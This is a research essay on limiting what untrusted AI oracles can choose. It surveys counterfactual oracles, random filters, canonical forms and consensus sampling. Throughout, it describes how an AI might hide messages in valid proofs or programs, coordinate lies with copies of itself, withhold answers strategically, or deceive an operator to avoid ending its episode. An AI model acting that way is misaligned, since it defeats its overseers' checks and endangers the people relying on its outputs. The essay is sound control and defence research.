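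Even a single answer from a short list can have large consequences, as with the choice between two sources of random numbers. Suppose an oracle is asked to choose among research projects, one of which would eventually let an AI take over the computer that issues the rewards. An oracle that foresees this would pick that project if the takeover comes before its reward is due. Giving the reward early reduces this danger, but people then have to judge a research project by its first few weeks.

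### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give answers of any length. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to erase its answer before anyone reads it. Call this event E, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is its answer, F is the true value, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². If E happens, an automatic system waits for the true value and pays the reward. If E doesn't happen, people shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.

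The paper includes an experiment with fictional companies that illustrates the effect. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a prediction. If people read a prediction o, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes

0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · o.

Suppose an oracle earns a score of 100 − (F − o)² for predictions that people read. It will answer 10.5. The profit is then 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the oracle gets the full 100 points for a result it brought about.

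Now suppose people erase the answer unread with a probability of 1% and reward the oracle only in those cases. Answering 6 gives an expected reward of 0.01 × 100 = 1, while answering 10.5 gives 0.01 × (100 − 4.5²), or about 0.8. A message that would persuade readers to release the oracle gets no reward in the 99% of cases where they read it, and the automatic system treats it as a failed prediction in the rest. The oracle therefore does best by answering 6.

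The oracle's prediction is correct for the case in which nobody reads it, but people usually do, and the profit is then 7.8. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 such companies, its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. Under their rules, even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have an average squared error of about 19 on the published predictions.

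Feedback is also slow. With an erasure probability of 1%, people have to ask roughly 100,000 questions to grade 1,000 answers, which they never see. If they ask whether a medical treatment works and the answer is erased, they have to test the treatment.

They also must not ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that users would in practice repeat or rephrase their questions until they got an answer.

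For proofs and programs, this reward has another weakness. A forecast has one best value, but every valid proof can earn the same reward from an automatic verifier. An oracle can therefore hide a message in a valid proof without changing its reward. If it has a reason unrelated to the reward to prefer one valid proof over another, the reward does not discourage it from choosing that proof.

### Oracles that learn a different goal

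Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward people have defined. Rubi and Johannes explain why training may not produce such an oracle. An oracle trained to predict events from historical records could learn to answer each question as accurately as possible without regard to its own influence. It could also learn to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive, or to minimise its total error. These goals lead to the same answers in training, because predictions can't change the past.

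The goals have different effects once people act on the answers. An oracle whose goal is the highest total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one whose goal is the lowest total error benefits from few questions. Either might give a bad answer now to influence what people ask later.

One commenter thought oracles would obviously care only about the current question by default. One of the post's authors replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in the training pushes towards it and no current test can guarantee it.

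An AI that cares only about the current episode can also have a reason to answer falsely. Suppose the operator sits in a sealed room with the AI, and opening the door ends the episode with no further reward. This setup is meant to make the AI indifferent to the outside world. But if the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, the AI gets more reward by answering "no", because after a "yes" the operator would leave and end the episode.

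Copies of an oracle might also help each other. Suppose each of two copies can lose one point on its own question to make the other's question easier, which gives the other copy three points. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will refuse. If each copy expects the other to reason as it does and reach the same decision, both will help, and each will end up two points ahead. Rubi and Johannes warn that oracles that reason this way could coordinate to manipulate people, even if each cares only about its own answer.

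Counterfactual oracles can undermine each other without any such reasoning. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have one and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but knows that people will read the other's. In the example with the company's profit, if people read the prediction b from one oracle, the other's best answer is

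a = 4.2 + 0.6b,

and similarly b = 4.2 + 0.6a. The only solution is a = b = 10.5 (ignoring the rare cases in which both answers are erased). Together, the two oracles make the self-fulfilling prediction that erasure was supposed to prevent.

### Honest predictions of hostile messages

An oracle can be dangerous even if it has learned the right goal and predicts accurately. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI that predicts text. People might ask it to predict a paper, published a year from now, that fully solves the problem of aligning AI with human aims. To do this, the AI has to consider who would write the paper.

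Suppose the oracle believes that humans have a one in 1,000 chance of solving the problem within a year, and that there is a one in 200 chance that a hostile superintelligent AI will exist by then and publish a fake solution to manipulate readers. By these estimates, if a solution appears, there is about an 83% chance that the hostile AI wrote it. The oracle will therefore most likely write what it thinks the hostile AI would write. The oracle doesn't need to be hostile or superintelligent itself to do this, though a weaker AI's imitation might be less effective.

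Erasure does not prevent this, because the hostile author belongs to the world the oracle is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an oracle asked to predict a world in which people ignored its answer may even give more weight to the possibility that a hostile AI tampered with the random draw. If the oracle gives tampering a prior probability of one in 1,000, and an honest draw erases 1% of answers, the probability rises to about 9% after an erasure. If an honest draw erases only one answer in 10,000, it rises to 91%. Making erasures rare to save answers therefore increases this risk.

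Predictions could also form a chain. An oracle that predicts next year's article may predict one whose author relied on another oracle's forecast for the year after, so a message could come from much further in the future. People could break the chain by promising not to use any one-year oracle for a year after an erasure. But with one question a day and a 1% erasure probability, they would average only 100 questions between year-long waits.

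Asking for less is a simpler precaution. If people ask for an article that humans have a 50% chance of writing within the year, and the chance of a hostile author stays at one in 200, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it falls from 83% to about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues add that people should never ask for more than the AI can do, because that raises the risk without improving the answer. But if people ask only for what humans could plausibly have produced, a superhuman AI can mainly save them time.

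Hubinger and colleagues also discuss accepting the risk that a hostile AI wrote the message, but requiring the message to be a machine-checkable proof. They doubt this would work, because people don't know how to verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and the verification would probably have weaknesses, especially if anyone reads the output.

Events since 2023 have weakened the first reason somewhat. Models now prove difficult theorems and write verified programs, though no one has yet formally specified what would count as a solution to the alignment problem. The bugs that people and AI models found in Lean in 2026 support the second reason. Hubinger and colleagues also cautiously assume, but have not shown, that reading a hostile superintelligence's text is always fatal. A provability oracle avoids this danger by destroying the proof, and a low-bandwidth oracle avoids it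 by permitting only answers that people wrote.

### Scrambling the question

People can also let the AI give a complete answer but disguise the question, so the AI can't tell what its answer will do. *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* proposes translating questions into puzzles about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. People would then rename the points at random, give the AI the renamed graphs and reverse the renaming in its solution.

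The essay's puzzle is to match the points of one graph to those of another so that the lines also match. The essay assumes that every problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into this puzzle, which nobody has proved. All such problems can be translated into the puzzle of colouring a graph's points with three colours so that joined points differ, and the same disguise works for that puzzle.

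Suppose a school asks an AI to schedule exams in history, physics and art over three days. Some students take both history and physics, and others take both physics and art, so neither pair can be on the same day. There are 12 acceptable timetables, which gives the AI almost 3.6 bits of choice. To limit that choice, the school replaces the subjects with random numbers and the days with random letters. The AI can see that one exam conflicts with both others, but it can't distinguish history from art, or Monday from Tuesday. It can still decide whether the other two exams are on the same day, so it controls one bit, and the random renaming determines the rest.

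Scrambling hides the names but leaves the structure visible, and the AI may recognise the structure of a large graph. In the essay's scenario, many questions contain a translation of all of Wikipedia. The AI decodes it and finds an article about itself that describes a common test problem. When it later receives that problem, it works out how people renamed the points and picks a solution that will start a nuclear war once they reverse the renaming.

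An AI could do this without Wikipedia if it knew how people translate questions. It could translate a few likely ones, such as a request for a sorting program, and look for a match. A graph with 30 points has about 2.7 × 10^32 possible numberings, but the AI wouldn't have to try them all, since it could compare how many lines meet at each point. To undo the disguise, it would need to match one graph to another, which is the same task the essay proposes giving it.

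People who scramble a question still get a full solution, so scrambling limits them much less than accepting only a one-bit answer. But it works only if the AI knows too little about the world to guess what they are asking. The essay assumes that the AI has learned only from scrambled problems. A language model's training data includes descriptions of sorting programs, exam timetables and the standard ways of turning them into graphs, which could help it guess the question. An AI trained without any of this might be much worse at solving the problems.

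## Forcing a unique or randomly selected answer

An AI that works out the original question behind a scrambled one can still choose among the valid answers. People can try to remove that choice by adding conditions until only one valid answer is left, or by randomly selecting which valid answers the verifier will accept.

### Extracting a proof with yes-or-no questions

In Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the owner of the bottle can destroy a genie or release it into a world from which it can't affect ours. Each genie wants to be released more than anything else, which gives the owner some leverage. The owner can conjure new genies at will and asks each one a single question. The genie has ten minutes to give the filter a proof that meets a stated condition. The filter then reports only "yes" or "no", like the one-bit oracle. The owner releases the genie after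 a "yes" and destroys it after a "no".

The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks the next genies for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and fixes each remaining digit the same way. This takes about two questions per digit. It yields the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first alphabetically among those of equal length. Christiano claimed that the genies had "exactly zero influence" over which proof came out.

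Suppose there are only three valid proofs, 0110, 1011 and 1101, and that the last contains a threat. Honest genies answer "no" for lengths 1 to 3 and "yes" for length 4. The questions about digits then lead to 0110.

But the genies can change the result with two lies. The one asked for a proof beginning with 0 withholds 0110, and the one asked for a proof beginning with 10 withholds 1011. The owner ends up with 1101 and believes it came first. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that nothing proves that a proof obtained this way is the shortest. In reply to a similar suggestion, Christiano said that a proof of that would often be too hard to find, even for a very capable AI.

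The owner destroys both liars, so the scheme is safe if no genie will sacrifice itself for the others. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict that the others are in the same position. Jacob Steinhardt, commenting as jsteinhardt, suggested that they could all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message. jimrandomh defended the scheme on its own assumptions, arguing that if a genie values its release above everything, the others can offer it nothing that would make up for being destroyed. But he doubted that a real AI would have such preferences, since an AI that took over the world might find a way to undo the punishment.

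A couple of years later, Wei Dai asked whether the genies might agree to cooperate before they know which of them will have to lie. In the example, the honest run takes ten questions and destroys five genies, because the owner also destroys those that had nothing to find. The dishonest run takes eleven questions and destroys six. A genie that commits before learning its question therefore raises its risk of destruction only from 50% to about 55%. It might accept the extra risk if an escaped AI would later reward all the genies.

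Christiano answered that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that "this scheme doesn't work". He had been unable to prove that a rational AI would always act to secure its own reward. For example, it might refuse to earn the reward because it suspected it was only a simulation of the real AI.

### Adding random conditions

Asking about every digit of a trillion-digit proof would take about two trillion questions. Christiano described a faster version that needs about 80. It uses random conditions, each met by about half of all possible proofs. For example, the owner can pick digit positions at random and toss a coin to decide whether the number of ones in those positions must be even or odd. If there are N valid proofs, about N/2^k of them meet k such conditions.

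The owner finds the right length by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 questions for a trillion possible lengths. The owner then uses another 40 questions to find how many random conditions the genies can meet at once. Only one or two valid proofs should then remain, so the last genie may send out a whole proof, because it has almost nothing to choose from.

This method comes from a theorem that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986. They showed that random conditions can turn a problem with many solutions into one with a single solution. Each proof survives with probability p = 1/2^k, and any two proofs survive independently of each other. The chance that exactly one survives is then at least

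Np(1 − Np).

If Np is between 1/4 and 1/2, this is at least 3/16, so the owner can expect to succeed within a few attempts.

Genies that coordinate can also defeat the faster version. Suppose there are 2^50 valid proofs, and one in 2^20 of them contains a threat. Honest genies can meet about 50 conditions. Dishonest ones can pretend they can meet only about 30, which leaves about a million valid proofs, one of which probably contains a threat. The owner's mistake is letting the genies' answers determine how many conditions to use.

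### A filter set in advance

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) describes a way for people to set the difficulty of finding an acceptable output before they ask the AI for one. The method doesn't rely on rewards or on the AI's honesty. People choose a number m and draw a random *hash function* h, which assigns every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1. The verifier accepts an output x only if it is valid and h(x) = 0.

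The hash function must give each output every number with equal probability, and must treat any two outputs independently. Each dangerous output then passes with probability 1/m. The chance that at least one of them passes can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most

|D| / m.

If no dangerous output passes, the AI can't submit one, however clever or hostile it is.

The filter must also leave something to submit. On average, μ = |S|/m valid outputs pass. Since any two outputs pass independently, the variance of this number is less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, then gives a probability of less than

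μ / μ² = m / |S|

that no valid output passes.

If 2^120 of the 2^200 valid outputs are dangerous and m = 2^160, both bounds equal 2^−40, about one in a trillion. People can therefore be almost certain that the AI has an output to submit and that none of the outputs it could submit is dangerous.

About 2^40 valid outputs still pass in this example, so the AI keeps 40 bits of choice. If a receiver decodes outputs with a secret key, any particular 40-bit message appears in about one output in 2^40, so the AI can expect to find about one passing output that carries the message it wants. The numbers in the example protect only against messages closer to 80 bits, or ten characters of plain text, and only if few such messages would do harm.

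The AI may be unable to find an output that passes. If it could only try valid outputs one after another, it would need about 2^160 attempts, which would take about 5 × 10^22 years at a billion billion attempts per second. It has to use the structure of the hash function instead, so Fischer suggests a simple family of functions rather than the scrambling kind that cryptographers use. He thinks a smaller m might be enough for an AI of limited ability. Some dangerous outputs would pass, but they would be too hard for the AI to find. This assumes that, as m grows, ordinary answers don't become hard to find faster than dangerous ones do.

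### Are dangerous answers rare?

Fischer needs D to be far smaller than S. He argues that an output is dangerous only if someone has heavily optimised it for a goal other than the one people asked for, and that heavily optimised outputs are rare. He limits this argument to modest requests, because most plans that would succeed in producing, say, 10^30 paperclips would be disastrous, whoever picked them. One commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare among plans that could decisively end the threat from hostile AI, because such plans tend to involve technology that could also be used to take over the world.

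In a comment on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that many dangerous plans need no optimisation. In his example, people ask for a plan to cure cancer and get a long list of commands for running experiments on rented computers. They inspect it and find no sabotage. But the plan stores its results in MongoDB, a common database program, without setting a password. Within hours, strangers find the database and download the backups, which include a copy of the AI. Gwern argued that systems are insecure unless someone works to secure them, so most plans may be insecure.

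Fischer replied that removing deliberate sabotage is still extremely useful, because people would then only have to protect against human attackers and accidents. In this case, they could keep the AI's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on another machine. Gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet, even though many would once have thought it unwise. Fischer agreed that his method doesn't solve that problem.

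The formula supports Gwern on the main point. The bound |D|/m equals the dangerous share of S multiplied by the average number of valid outputs that pass. For the AI to have an answer, at least one must pass, so no value of m can bring the bound below the dangerous share. In Endor Labs' tests, more than half of the working code from Claude Fable 5.1 failed the security checks. If random valid programs fail as often, a random filter offers almost no protection.

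Randomly selected programs may be worse. Suppose S contains every valid program file of a fixed size, including files padded with meaningless comments. Shortening a program by one character leaves room for another character of padding, which allows up to 256 times as many versions. A program that omits a 25-character precaution could therefore have 2^200 times as many versions as one that includes it, so a random draw from S would nearly always pick a program without the precaution. People should strip out padding before they apply the filter, and should not assume that a random valid program resembles one a careful programmer would write.

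Gwern also claimed that a single bit of choice could be enough. If the AI can pick between MongoDB and PostgreSQL, a database with safer default settings, it can pick MongoDB every time. Another commenter replied that the filter doesn't give the AI that kind of choice. If two plans pass, they are random, and the AI can't control how they differ. If half of all valid plans use MongoDB, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two does, so the AI can raise the probability of MongoDB from 50% to 75%, not to 100%. Fischer agreed. But with 2^40 plans to choose from, the AI would almost certainly find one that uses MongoDB, so the correction only helps if people set m close to |S|.

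With m = |S|, about one valid output passes on average, which leaves the AI almost no choice. Fischer notes that this approximates a random draw from S, as in quantilization. A perfectly random hash would leave no valid output about 37% of the time, so people would often have to try again.

### What to do after a refusal

If the AI submits nothing, people may be tempted to lower m so that more outputs pass. A commenter proposed starting with a huge m and slowly reducing it until a proof arrived, at which point only a few outputs would pass. Fischer warned that this is dangerous if the AI strategically withholds answers, a tactic that already works against a customer who relaxes the rules. In the example with 2^120 dangerous outputs, lowering m from 2^160 to 2^125 raises the bound on the risk from one in a trillion to 3%, and lowering it to 2^120 raises the bound to 100%.

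Drawing a new hash function with the same m is much safer. Each draw adds at most |D|/m to the risk, so even 1,000 draws would keep it below one in a billion. Redrawing wouldn't help if the search is too hard for the AI.

People who have estimated |S| correctly can also learn something from a refusal. With m = 2^160, some valid output almost certainly passes, so an AI that submits nothing either couldn't find one or didn't want to. Fischer suggests asking other AIs the same question and comparing the results, but concedes that all AIs above some level of ability might adopt the same withholding strategy.

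The estimate of |S| is a weak point. Fischer proposes studying similar problems with known solutions, but admits that he doesn't know exactly how to choose m. He hopes the gap between |D| and |S| is wide enough that a rough estimate will do, and describes the method as a last resort.

### From unique answers to a limit on behaviour

David Dalrymple, who started the British Safeguarded AI programme, would first look for problems that have only one valid answer and add random selection only if that fails. He outlined this approach in five steps in a comment under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. In the same discussion, Manheim argued that the gate can detect whatever a receiver can.

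The easiest case is a provably unique output. A request for the prime factors of a number in ascending order has exactly one correct answer, so the answer can't contain a hidden message. For other requests, the AI could supply a proof that no second answer exists. The AI could choose among many valid versions of that proof, so the verifier should check the proof and then delete it. A unique answer can still be harmful, even though the AI didn't select it.

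When a request has several answers that differ only in ways nobody cares about, a trusted program can replace each answer with a *canonical form*, one agreed representative of all equivalent versions. In a proof with 40 independent steps, sorting the steps alphabetically eliminates the 159 bits that their order could carry. The school that needed an exam timetable could name its days in the order the exams first use them. If it doesn't matter which day is which, this reduces the 12 acceptable timetables to two, so the AI can still choose one bit. Scrambling the question also left it one bit, but the canonical form works even if the AI knows what the school is asking.

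A canonical form may be hard to compute. No known method is guaranteed to find one quickly for every large graph, and no such method can exist for programs in general.

Dalrymple's third step is to keep the answer in a sealed box and let people learn about it only by asking questions. They have to prove that each question would get the same response from every equivalent version of the answer. If the box contains a graph whose points are coloured with three colours, people may ask whether points 3 and 8 have the same colour, but not which colour point 3 has, since that depends on an arbitrary choice of names for the colours. The box must also hide how long it takes to respond, or people will learn more from the timing than the permitted responses reveal.

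For most practical problems, though, valid answers differ in how they behave. People then need an upper limit on the number of different behaviours. The logarithm of that number is the capacity. Dalrymple suggests that two bits per day might be acceptable. At that rate, an AI could send a 128-bit encryption key in 64 days. The limit would therefore be too loose for a system that holds such a key, although a human spy would find the rate frustratingly slow.

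When there are too many behaviours, Dalrymple would use *entropy regularization*, which rewards a system for spreading its choices over the valid answers. He proposes doing this with GFlowNets, neural networks that build an object step by step and are trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its score. If every correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, an ideal network produces all correct answers equally often. The random numbers would come from a source the AI can't influence. People would then try to bound the KL divergence between the system's behaviour and a central average of all correct behaviours.

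Dalrymple said he had not worked out the details. Real networks may not reach the intended probabilities. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) gives simple cases in which no such network can, and a design change that makes more distributions reachable. If the untrusted AI trains the network, people also have to check that it hasn't built in a preference. Small leaks also add up. A commenter in the discussion estimated that it may be feasible to prevent a leak of one bit per sentence, but that a text of 1,000 sentences could still leak 1,000 bits. That is enough to smuggle out a short message, but not a gigabyte of data.

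### Signatures with no room for a message

Cryptographers have used both uniqueness and randomisation against the hidden channels that Simmons found in digital signatures, where the signer puts a hidden message in a number that is supposed to be random. A *unique signature* scheme uses no such number, and the verifier accepts only one signature for each signed message and public key.

Suppose the public key in a simple version of the RSA scheme consists of 33 and the exponent 3, and the number to be signed is 8. A signature s is valid if s³ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 33. The signer raises 8 to a secret exponent, 7, and divides the result by 33. The remainder, 2, is the signature, and it passes because 2³ = 8. No other number from 0 to 32 would pass, because no two of them have cubes with the same remainder.

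This depends on the signer choosing the key honestly. If the signer publishes 35 instead of 33, the numbers 2, 22 and 32 are all valid signatures for 8, and the signer can convey about 1.6 bits by choosing among them. The signer therefore has to prove that the key allows only one signature per message. Even then, the signer can hide information in the choice of key and can refuse to sign. Likewise, if an AI claims that its answer is unique, people have to check that claim as well as the answer.

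Some cryptographic tasks require randomness. If encryption were deterministic, an eavesdropper could see when someone sent the same message twice. In 2015, Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced the *reverse firewall*, a device that protects users from their own possibly corrupted computers. It sits between the computer and the outside world and changes the computer's messages so that they can't leak secrets.

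ElGamal encryption shows how this can work. Using the same public numbers p, ω and k as Simmons's signer, a sender encrypts a message m as the pair

(ω^r, m · k^r) modulo p,

where r should be random but may contain a hidden message. The firewall draws its own random number t and multiplies the two parts by ω^t and k^t. The pair becomes

(ω^(r+t), m · k^(r+t)) modulo p.

The ciphertext still decrypts to m after the firewall adds t to r, but r + t is random whatever r the sender chose, so any message the sender hid in r is lost. The firewall does this without knowing m or any secret key. People can therefore place several firewalls from different suppliers in a row, and only one of them has to draw t honestly to destroy the hidden message.

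A verifier for AI output could similarly shuffle the independent steps of a proof or randomly reorder customers who share a surname. This achieves as much as a canonical form and may be easier when nobody can compute one. But it requires a way to identify which changes leave the output correct. The verifier could safely reorder records, but it couldn't replace a program with a random one that behaves differently and still meets the specification. It also can't remove a message from anything the user wants to keep, including m itself.

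### Agreement between several models

People can also compare several AI models and accept only outputs that more than one of them might have produced. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for this with a proven guarantee. The algorithm requires drawing outputs from each model and looking up how likely each model was to produce a given output. Language models allow this because they assign a probability to every possible next piece of text.

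Suppose there are k models and people think that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It then accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

Consider a case with three models, two of them safe. If all three produce an ordinary program with a probability of 1%, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts the program when it draws it. If the hostile model produces a leaking program 90% of the time, while each safe model produces it once in a trillion attempts, the two smallest probabilities average 10^−12 and all three average about 0.3. The algorithm then draws the leaking program in about 30% of rounds but accepts it only about three times in a trillion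 draws. The probability of a leak in each round is therefore about one in a trillion, the same as if the algorithm sampled only the safe models.

The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability across the s safest models. This bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" or recognise a leak. Fischer's filter, by contrast, requires an estimate of how many outputs are dangerous.

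Kalai and colleagues also show that the algorithm behaves exactly as if the safe models had drawn R outputs and the hostile models could only choose one of them to release or release none. This leaves R + 1 options, so each response leaks at most log2(R + 1) bits, about 3.5 bits for R = 10, though leaks add up over repeated requests.

The drawback is that the algorithm may give no answer, and how often this happens depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on leakage to about 5.5 bits.

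Overlap can be tiny for long texts. Suppose two safe models write the same 100-step proof, and each step has two equivalent wordings. One model uses the first wording 60% of the time, and the other model uses it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single step but only about 0.04 for the whole proof. For a 400-step proof, it is less than one in 10,000. Kalai and colleagues consider the method more natural for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. They also suggest steering models towards a shared "canonical distribution", which for text would serve a similar purpose to Dalrymple's canonical forms.

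A test of consensus sampling used three image sources. Two generated ordinary pictures with the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in a picture that looked normal. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. In 30 trials at each setting, consensus sampling never released one. It gave no answer in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

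The mechanism worked in the experiment, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check, but the conditions were favourable. The two safe sources were identical, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source always produced the same picture for a given prompt and key, which made it easy to distinguish. With only 30 trials, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

In another test, they hid short secrets in 64-bit strings. A one-bit secret appeared in half of the safe models' strings by chance, so the algorithm had little basis for rejecting it. It suppressed longer secrets more strongly, because the safe models rarely produced them. The same limit applies to flaws that are common in safe models' work. If safe models often omit a database password, they will agree on plans without one. Kalai, in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, warned that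 the guarantee means little if models misbehave 5% of the time, since even a factor of 10 raises that to 50%.

The method also assumes that enough of the models are safe. To plant a backdoor, an attacker would have to corrupt more than k − s of them with the same trigger. But three copies of one hostile model would match exactly, and separately trained models can share weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues note that some "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, work on many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task.

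Requiring agreement excludes answers that only the most capable model could find. If one AI can prove a difficult theorem and the others can't, the others will give its proof almost no probability and the algorithm will return no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a lone "genius" model might also be the malicious one. People can check a theorem's proof and then delete it, so they don't need the other models to agree. If only one AI can write a program, people would have to give up the program or find another way to limit what that AI can choose.
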